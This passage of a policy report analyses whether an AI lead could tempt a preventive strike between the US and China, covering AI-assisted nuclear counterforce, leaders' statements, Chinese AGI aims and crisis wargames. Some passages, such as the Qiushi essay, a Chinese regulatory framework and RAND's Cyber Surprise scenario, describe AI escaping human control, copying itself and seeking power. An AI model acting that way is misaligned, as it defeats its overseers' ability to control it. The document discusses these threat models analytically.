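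Leaders would have good reason to hesitate even if their advisers were confident. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, discussed this on the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons, since he would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on that basis. The country best able to attempt such a strike would also be winning the AI race, so it would usually have less need to gamble.

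Specialists disagree about the value of a strike that destroys only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal. Many academics think destroying 90 percent would be almost useless, since the remainder could still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, see a large difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If they are right, AI could strengthen American threats without making a perfect strike possible, and Beijing would have reason to worry much sooner.

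### Submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar cannot penetrate seawater, so navies rely mainly on sound, and a modern submarine is very quiet compared with waves and shipping. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites searching for surface wakes. Winter-Levy still thinks tracking every submarine would be extremely difficult. Underwater drones have limited endurance and cannot easily communicate without giving themselves away. Covering the oceans would take huge numbers of them, some in waters that the rival controls. The rival could also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who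 concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

The main dissent is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) by Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Pimpale proposes large constellations of satellites that would use radar to spot submarine wakes and lasers to detect submarines as deep as 200 meters. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The 200-meter figure looks optimistic, because NASA's ICESat-2, a laser satellite built mainly to measure ice, has mapped the seabed only to about 40 meters in clear water. A purpose-built satellite would do better, but light fades exponentially with depth and clouds block lasers.

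China's submarines may be easier to track than American ones because China's have to pass through a few straits to reach the open Pacific. The US Navy used similar chokepoints to track Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, though never well enough to destroy them all at once. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that even watching the straits would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. China could also keep its submarines close to home, where its navy can protect them.

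Mobile launchers are a more promising target for AI. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training image-recognition software, and the United States already collects more satellite data than its analysts can examine. But a launcher can move after a satellite detects it and before a warhead arrives. At 60 kilometers an hour, it could be up to 10 kilometers away after ten minutes and 30 kilometers away after half an hour. If one warhead could destroy a launcher anywhere within 3 kilometers, the attacker would need at least 11 warheads to cover the area after ten minutes and 100 after half an hour. Halving the delay cuts the number of warheads by three-quarters, so faster analysis could matter a great deal.

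The same calculation favors the defender if its launchers drive faster. The defender can also hang netting over roads, build decoys, or attack the satellites in a crisis. Most of these countermeasures are cheap and do not require advanced AI. According to a Modern War Institute essay, AI may also help the defender hide, for example by inserting fake images into a rival's satellite feeds.

Hiding protects only weapons that have left their bases. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that in peacetime most of a country's arsenal sits in silos, ports and garrisons whose locations are known, so an attacker could concentrate on finding a few submarines at sea and hitting everything else quickly. This is probably the most dangerous gap in the argument that hidden forces are safe. A threatened country can close it by keeping more weapons on patrol, but this leads to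 more accidents and gives rivals more chances to misread its movements.

### Missile defense

A defender has less than 30 minutes to detect the launch of a long-range missile, track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them. Attackers can add cheap decoys or use hypersonic missiles that change course. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but definitely not Russia's.

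Aschenbrenner's example is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99 percent of roughly 300 missiles and drones, more than half of which were slow drones. A 99 percent success rate against 300 nuclear warheads would let three through.

Pimpale thinks missile defense has failed because of its cost, and that an AI lead could change this. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. In his example, AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million each. The leading country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

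That example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold reduction by the mid-2030s, which would make the two prices equal. Even a tenfold reduction is ambitious. Research and administration make up between about half and 70 percent of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines. If AI eliminated all of that spending, rockets would still cost between a third and half as much as they do now. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale argues that this is possible because many parts are expensive mainly due to the engineering and testing behind them. For example, a device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

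A country facing an excellent missile shield could also stop relying on missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean and destroy a port. In his essay for Perry World House, Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory in advance, as traffickers do with drugs. This might preserve deterrence, but it would be very destabilizing. If one such weapon were discovered in an American city, it would cause a crisis at least as serious as the Cuban Missile Crisis.

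### Cyberattacks on command systems

An attacker might not need to find the weapons if it could stop the order to launch them. Command systems include warning satellites, radars, bunkers, aircraft and radio links. Some bunkers are 700 meters underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken the other parts of these systems, and the hardest to assess, because governments keep both their networks and their methods of attack secret.

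AI systems have already found many previously unknown flaws in ordinary software, but nuclear command networks are a harder target. Governments isolate parts of them from the internet, run several different systems side by side, and can use AI to find and repair flaws before an attacker exploits them. Fearon recommends stricter isolation and printed tables of random codes. Even Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system outright, though it might confuse or delay one.

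An attacker would also have to hide inside the network until the moment of the strike, and a defender that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a war. The attacker could practice only on a model of the network, which would be only as accurate as its intelligence about the real one. Any disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored communications. Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on the order to retaliate.

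### Whether countermeasures would keep up

Fearon doubts that AGI could make a disarming strike reliable, because thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right in an operation that nobody could test. The defender can add decoys, randomize its movements and find new ways to deliver its weapons. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, but thinks nuclear weapons would hardly be the main problem then.

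Physics supports part of his argument. Radar cannot penetrate the deep ocean, and no AI could predict a route that a general chooses by tossing a coin in private. But physics would still allow a country to deploy millions of underwater sensors or tens of thousands of interceptors. Whether they would work depends on engineering, money and the rival's response.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, makes the stronger argument that combining all the sensor data needed for a perfect strike may be computationally intractable, even for superintelligence. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Intractability results usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and an attacker might manage with good approximations. But an approximation that misses a few weapons may not be good enough, as the survival arithmetic shows.

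Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach much the same conclusion as Fearon but put more weight on timing. Countermeasures protect a country only if it adopts them before its rival can exploit the weakness. If AI progressed from human level to far beyond it within months, a country might need years to catch up. A rival would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors going into orbit, but it might never notice that the United States had become much better at analyzing data it already collected. A breakthrough in analysis is therefore more likely to create a dangerous period of vulnerability. Even then, the leading country would need time to test its new methods and change its war plans.

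On present evidence, Fearon and the two podcast guests have the stronger argument for the next several years. Their argument is weakest if a breakthrough happens very fast, because most of the countermeasures they describe take time.

### Fear of vulnerability

A government could still act rashly because it believed a disarming strike was possible. In the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought its deterrent was about to fail. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, but he accepts that mutual fear in an intense crisis is a real danger.

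The countermeasures to AI could preserve nuclear deterrence but still undermine strategic stability. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears cyberattacks might let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons, or adopt launch on warning, which means retaliating as soon as sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands.

The Chinese scholars Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argue in a Shanghai policy journal that American military AI could expose China's missile bases and submarines while improving American missile defenses. They think this would make an American first strike more tempting and push China to make its forces more mobile and better hidden. Some of their evidence, such as new data storage for an old American command network, has little to do with AI. Whether or not they overstate American capabilities, their article shows how a Chinese analyst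 can read ordinary modernization as part of a plan to disarm China. It is not an official statement, and they also call for cooperation with Washington on military AI.

Sarah Kreps, a Cornell University political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, developing AGI quickly and fairly openly could be safer than a long, secretive race. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a military exercise.

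Her argument depends heavily on governments being able to follow each other's progress through test results and computing power, which is least likely for the secret military uses that would threaten nuclear forces. Better information would also not help if it showed that one country was about to lose its deterrent. Brundage sees speed itself as a danger, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and gives governments less time to agree on rules.

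### Decision speed

Governments may have to judge a possible attack in minutes. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could travel 2,000 kilometers in about ten minutes, but Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order retaliation. A government that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in that time has a reason to launch on warning, or even to strike first.

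AI could make this worse by speeding up conventional war. Ding and Jiang cite a project at Carnegie Mellon University that cut battlefield decision times from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They expect commanders under such time pressure to rely on AI recommendations, even if they formally make the decisions themselves. Software trained on very little real data might then mistake a conventional attack on a base that also houses nuclear weapons for the start of a nuclear war. They also worry that American designers could build their own expectation of Chinese hostility into the software.

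Horowitz finds plausible arguments on both sides and too little evidence to choose between them. Armed forces want reliable weapons and human control, so they have strong reasons not to automate nuclear decisions. But people often trust machines too much. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. A future officer might defer to a more impressive system that raised the same false alarm.

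Such deference would be a mistake even if the system were very good, because nuclear attacks are so rare. If the chance of a surprise attack were one in 1,000 each year, and the system detected every attack but also gave one false alarm a decade, only about one alarm in 100 would be real. If AI reduced false alarms to one a century, officers would see the system become ten times better, but still only about one alarm in 11 would be real.

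Horowitz expects confidence in military AI to exceed its abilities at first, fall too low after accidents, and eventually match what the systems can do. He considers the early overconfidence the most dangerous. Too little trust would also be harmful, because officers might ignore a system that had correctly identified a false alarm.

Used well, AI could give leaders more time to decide. If a missile would arrive in ten minutes, cutting the time analysts need to confirm the launch from eight minutes to two would give leaders eight minutes to decide instead of two. Ding and Jiang recommend better warning systems for China for this reason, so scholars in both countries see this use of AI as stabilizing.

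The extra minutes help only if people use them to check the warning, which the governments' promises of human control do not guarantee. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that nuclear states have not agreed on what keeping a human "in the loop" means. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, for example, does not say whether a person must verify the data behind a decision to launch.

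## What leaders and official documents say about winning the AI race

Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to strike early only if they believed an American lead in AI would be decisive and lasting. President Trump talks as if winning the AI race would settle everything, though his administration's policies are more moderate. Chinese leaders treat AI as important to national power and have begun to warn about losing control of it, but they have not said publicly that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others.

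### The American position

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. The next day, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face stricter regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. A day later, he complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, which he said pleased only China.

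Trump did not explain what the winner would gain or whether the loser could catch up. He was also arguing against regulation at the time, so the slogan is weak evidence that he expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage. His tone had changed by November. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

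The AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins "Winning the Race", contains more than 90 measures, most of them about cutting regulation, building data centers and exporting American technology. David Sacks, who coordinated the plan, said the United States had to win to remain the leading economic and military power. The plan's introduction argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country can lose that kind of lead gradually and win it back, so the plan gives a rival much less reason to panic than a race to superintelligence would.

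The clearest official call for a race to AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 report recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). The commission wanted Congress to fund AI and data-center companies through multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon to give those companies' supplies its highest priority rating.

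Congress does not appear to have created a government program to build AGI. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump established by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but it mainly directs the Department of Energy to combine government data and supercomputers into an AI platform for scientific research. Private companies still lead the American effort to build AGI.

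Chinese readers may think the US has more of a plan to lead in AGI than it does. An article in China-US Focus describes an executive order from Trump's first term as reinforcing a strategy to lead in AGI, but that order was about AI research, data and training in general.

### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, not to achieve AGI. In the AI Plus initiative of August 2025, the government set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that Beijing also wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value to other industries. None of these targets is for reaching AGI, which supports Chan's claim. However, Chan co-wrote *Full Stack*, so the two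 sources are not independent.

Spending also suggests that AGI is a lower priority in China than in the United States. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But Chan attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital. A government that lacks the chips and capital to race to AGI has good reason to say it is not interested. If the shortage partly explains Beijing's aims, they could change once Chinese factories can make enough good chips.

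Other researchers think AGI is already central to Beijing's strategy. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) calls it a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning. The article traces this priority to the 2017 national AI plan and to a 2018 Politburo session in which Xi urged scientists to strengthen basic theory. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also describes AGI as a goal of China's national government.

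The best evidence for this view is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry backed in 2020. Its director, Zhu Songchun, has compared its work to "two bombs, one satellite", the program that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. But CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes the institute as the only Chinese laboratory that openly makes AGI its sole mission. A government making an all-out effort would probably have more than one such laboratory. A director seeking state support also has an obvious reason to make that comparison.

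Part of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a broadly useful system that need not match human thinking. Chinese writers usually mean the second, according to a translator's note to Zhu, in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. When the Politburo used the term in 2023, some Western observers thought China's leaders had embraced AGI. A couple of months later, the Party newspaper People's Daily described the term as meaning systems that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialized AI, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*.

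That reading is harder to defend for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030). ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that the plan lists the term separately from general-purpose large models, so here it probably does mean AGI. This does not contradict Chan, because AGI can be one research topic in a very long plan without being its overall goal, and the plan gives robotics a more prominent place.

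*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that China sees AI in robots, drones and vehicles as a critical path to human-level intelligence, whereas many American companies expect to get there with language models. If so, the size of China's language models would understate its effort to build AGI. But many Chinese officials support robots for the simpler reason that factories can use them now. According to *American Affairs*, the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology, much like electricity.

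Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek wants to at least double the size of every department so that it can be a "driving force" behind AGI, and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) plans to spend the proceeds of a stock listing on pursuing AGI too, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Jacquesthibs has the impression that such companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. The distinction matters because a country that expected AI to stop near the human level would have much less to fear from coming second.

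Jacob Stokes of CNAS considered four interpretations of what is happening in China and concluded in August 2026 that the country's approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. He thinks AGI might never become China's main aim, though he still wants Washington to study how it might stop a Chinese AGI project. His conclusion fits the evidence better than either extreme. China's government is keeping its options open by funding one AGI institute and listing AGI in a plan while measuring success by adoption.

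China's calm is also evidence of what its leaders believe. At a Washington event in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the American lead had not been more destabilizing. He said that if he were Xi and believed American laboratories' predictions, he would find the lead nearly intolerable. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart 2025) reports that the panel mostly left the question unanswered. The most likely answer is that Xi does not believe the predictions, though he might instead believe them and expect China to catch up.

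### The *Qiushi* essay

In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay by Qing Yuan that Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, considers the strongest warning about AI to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

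The essay took a scenario that Chinese officials already knew from a technical framework and put it before a much wider Party readership. That framework, issued under China's internet regulator in September 2024, warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power. A version published a year later added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in Prothom Alo. In July 2026, Xi said AI should "always remain under human control".

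It is still uncertain how much the essay reveals about policy. Some readers take it as the journal's own view, and jacquesthibs notes that it does not call for slowing AI down. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. The warning is one sentence in a passage that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and military software that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing also criticizes "individual countries" for repeated unilateral export controls and blames those controls for declining trust between the major powers. Beijing therefore had a diplomatic reason to publish the essay, which appeared three days before Xi met Trump.

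If Chinese leaders take an intelligence explosion seriously, that could either strengthen or weaken stability. Qing describes a danger to all of humanity, which gives both countries a reason to cooperate. But a government that expects AI to improve itself very quickly must also consider which country will be ahead when that begins. Belief in an intelligence explosion is one of the main steps in the argument for a preventive attack, and until recently Beijing gave little public sign of sharing that belief.

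### How Chinese security officials see American companies

Chinese security officials and researchers seem more worried about American AI than China's economic planners are. In September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. His concern was hacking tools that already existed, so it did not depend on any belief about AGI.

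Chinese military researchers have also tended to treat private American AI as a form of state power. *Demonstrating Restraint* quotes a 2025 work by Xiao, who found that these researchers "consistently drew connections" between Google DeepMind's abilities and the power of the American state. The example was AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. DeepMind is based in London, and AlphaGo had no military use.

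This matters because Beijing could feel threatened by a breakthrough that Washington neither ordered nor controlled. It also counts against Karl Mueller's suggestion that Beijing might be reassured by doubts about whether the US government could control a company's AGI. The Chinese reading is more plausible because the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. But military researchers do not decide whether to go to war, and they may exaggerate a foreign threat to win money for their own projects.

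Qi, a professor at Peking University, argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* (2026) that the Chinese and US armed forces invest faster because each is afraid of falling behind, and that they could "win the race but lose security". He does not think reassurance alone would solve the problem, because each side also wants to use AI to change the military balance in its favor.

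### What surveys can add

Surveys provide little evidence about whether decision-makers expect an AI lead to be decisive. In the largest survey of experts, conducted in 2023, the combined estimate of 2,778 AI researchers was a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years. Many researchers now expect AGI much earlier than 2047. But the questions were about technology, and a researcher could expect explosive progress without expecting one country to monopolize it.

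Public opinion is only indirect evidence of leaders' views. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. This suggests that most Americans do not see speed as a matter of national survival. No comparable survey of senior officials seems to exist in either country, and Chinese officials probably wouldn't answer one candidly.

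### Whether talk of a race causes one

Some critics think American companies created much of the race by talking about it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the companies promoted the idea of a contest with China, which helps them argue for public support and against regulation. In August 2026, for example, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

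The journalist Derek Thompson often hears people in the industry argue, similarly, that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) observes that many of them admit they are not experts on China just before predicting what China will do. People in Washington told Qian that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could slow down, but they could not say how big. Unless the size of that lead is specified, the argument can justify racing indefinitely.

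Talk of an unstoppable race would matter most in the version of RAND's game in which racing does more expected harm than good. Restraint in that version depends on trust, which constant talk of this kind could destroy.

The counterargument is that the competition is real. China's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, years before American companies began lobbying about a race to AGI. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2026 that China still aims to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. DeepSeek and Zhipu are trying to build AGI for their own reasons. Even Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China have legitimate concerns.

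American talk of AGI has not persuaded everyone in China to pursue it. The scholar Di Dongsheng portrays the American pursuit of AI as something like a religious quest for "the singularity", the moment when machines surpass humans. In *China's AI Strategy*, he favors spreading cheap Chinese AI around the world instead.

On balance, the critics are right that the language is dangerous, but they probably overestimate how much of the rivalry it created. Competition for customers, standards or better weapons gives neither country an obvious reason to attack first, but slogans such as Trump's make it sound like a contest for permanent dominance, which would give them one.

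### How quickly beliefs could change

There is much less evidence about Chinese beliefs than about American ones. Chinese leaders rarely answer unscripted questions, so outsiders have to rely on plans, speeches and the work of scholars who may have no influence. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* warns that people fill this gap with guesses, including that China is hiding its own Manhattan Project. It adds that Chinese companies often have no agreed definition of AGI, so an executive's remark about it may be only a personal view.

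A single demonstration can change leaders' beliefs, so even an accurate account of them could soon be out of date. The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and the United States created NASA within a year. China published its 2017 AI plan two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. When DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, some Western commentators declared that China had leapfrogged the United States, as RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* recounts. American models were still ahead, so the release changed beliefs far more than the balance of power.

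Beijing's apparent doubts about superintelligence therefore make a preventive attack unlikely for now, but those doubts could disappear suddenly. If Chinese leaders became convinced only after an American laboratory had demonstrated something close to superintelligence, they might have just weeks or months to respond. They might decide that it was too late to attack, or attack in a hurry with poor intelligence about what they were trying to stop.

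## Crisis exercises with officials and experts

If leaders had only weeks to respond to an AI breakthrough, much would depend on how they reasoned under pressure. Researchers study this by putting former officials and experts into simulated crises. In one series, players who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses than the others did. But few if any of the players were Chinese, and the best-documented scenarios are about how Washington would react to a Chinese breakthrough, even though an American one is more likely on current evidence.

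### Two Moonshots

RAND's "Day After AGI" series appears to be the largest set of these exercises. Players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic disruption says each game usually has ten to 16 players and lasts two hours. By October 2025, RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says the total has since reached the hundreds.

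Six groups played the Two Moonshots scenario described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). They probably had about 70 participants in total, based on the average of about 12 per run in another scenario, which had 119 participants over ten runs (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, in *Infinite Potential*).

In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

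The players had to decide how much to believe each claim. They disagreed about what was holding American companies back, but often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also discussed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Above all, they wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage.

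Players who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also gave more serious thought to measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous.

Players also disagreed about whether to worry more about China or about AI itself. Those more worried about China wanted to speed up American progress or slow China's. Those more worried about AI were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. In game-theory models of the AI race, whether a country races is determined by the same two considerations, the value of winning and the expected harm from a disaster.

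Two Moonshots does not prove that belief in a lasting advantage makes people aggressive. RAND did not assign these beliefs at random, and players who already distrusted China may have been more likely to assume that a Chinese lead would be permanent.

### Cyber Surprise

RAND also ran six sessions of a scenario called Cyber Surprise in 2025 and published the results in March 2026. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials, according to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*.

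In the scenario, the United States learns that China has an AI system that can analyze, write and repair software. China begins fixing its networks unusually fast, and American spies start to lose access they have had for years. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing, but the culprit could also be an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, or a third party.

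Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared. Others suggested trying to steal the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in power and thought preventing one could justify the risk of retaliation, which is the logic of a preventive attack.

The players also did not know how capable the Chinese system was, how far comparable American models had progressed, or who was behind the attacks. If an AI system had escaped its operators' control, sabotaging it might have helped both countries, but might also have started a conflict with a government that had not chosen to attack.

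Part of this scenario came true in April 2026 with the roles reversed, when Anthropic's Mythos gave American companies a head start in finding and repairing software flaws. Any Chinese spies who relied on those flaws would have been losing access too, yet Beijing did not visibly retaliate. The comparison is imperfect because the American head start was short, no wave of attacks accompanied Mythos, and Beijing could have retaliated in secret. Still, it suggests that governments may react more calmly to this kind of surprise than RAND's players did.

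RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" describes seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, in a campaign that escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players had similar trouble identifying the attacker, and struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. RAND wrote this ambiguity into the scenario, so the games can show how people handle it but not how common it would be.

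### Intelligence Rising

Players in these RAND scenarios advise only one government, whereas in Intelligence Rising, an older game, people play both sides. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 Intelligence Rising games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had eight to 12 players, though some at conferences had up to 60.

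The players usually form four teams, which represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each two-year turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides up its AI research effort, and it can keep either choice secret. All the teams commit to their choices before a facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. The race ends with AI that could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether the AI is safe.

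In "quite a few" games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from getting this technology. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the trailing side felt justified because, without an earlier agreement protecting its independence, it saw the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. The researchers became much more worried about war over AI as they ran the games. In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement.

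Fear of the AI itself did little to slow the race. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

Taiwan came up often. In about a third of the most recent games, China acted against the island mainly because it needed computing power, and its forces seized TSMC's factories. RAND's written Taiwan scenario is vaguer about what Beijing would do. Losing Taiwan's chips set American companies back but did not stop them, and it made the world less stable. In one typical sequence, a Chinese blockade slowed American research and provoked a US response that damaged trust, though the fighting did not spread.

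This finding supports the argument that a blockade would come too late to stop an American breakthrough that was already close, but only weakly, because the facilitators decided how much damage each disruption did. The designers also made military and cyber power ways to win, which encouraged teams to build and use them.

The same three people helped design the games, ran them and interpreted the results. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, and eight were entirely online. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk.

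### The CSIS experiment

In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran an exercise that was closer to a scientific experiment. *Algorithmic Stability* reports on its 29 players, who each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They played "Green State", a nuclear power defending a small ally against a nuclear-armed rival, "Purple State". CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both the same scenario, except that only one group knew how much AI Purple State used.

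The crisis had three rounds:

1. Purple State threatens the ally over a maritime dispute. Each player chooses three responses from a menu of 24.
2. Purple State fires missiles at two of the ally's bases, killing four of Green State's military advisers.
3. Purple State attacks Green State's own airfields, ports, satellites and warning radars, and threatens to use nuclear weapons.

In the first round, both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and their responses were about equally forceful on average. The informed group chose more of the mildest options, while the uninformed group chose more medium-strength ones (60 percent of its choices, compared with 36 percent of the informed group's) to test what its rival could do.

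The two groups differed most clearly in the third round. The informed group preferred limited strikes that left room for a settlement. The uninformed group hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons, hoping that a strong blow would end the fighting. The groups' estimates of the risk of nuclear war did not differ significantly.

The sample is too small to support CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it. With about 15 players in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only very large differences, such as 25 percent of one group choosing force and 75 percent of the other. The third-round result might also be a fluke, because CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, six independent comparisons would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false positive.

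### Fear of the lead or uncertainty about it

Players might choose force because they fear a lasting shift in power or because they can't tell how strong their rival is. Better information would help mainly in the second case.

The exercises suggest that fear of a lasting lead is the main motive for aggression. In Intelligence Rising, the trailing side could attack knowing, from published research or espionage, that its rival was close to success. In Two Moonshots, the players who expected a lasting advantage were more aggressive.

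Uncertainty seems to make that fear more dangerous. Nobody in Two Moonshots could measure how much AGI would be worth, so players relied on what they already believed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that building up cyber power was more destabilizing than building up ordinary military forces, perhaps because teams could do it in secret. The CSIS experiment suggests that uncertainty alone can lead to heavier strikes once fighting has started, since neither group knew of any AI lead held by its rival, and the informed group believed the two sides were evenly matched.

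Cyber Surprise cannot settle the question, because its players faced a superior rival and poor information at the same time.

### The missing Chinese players

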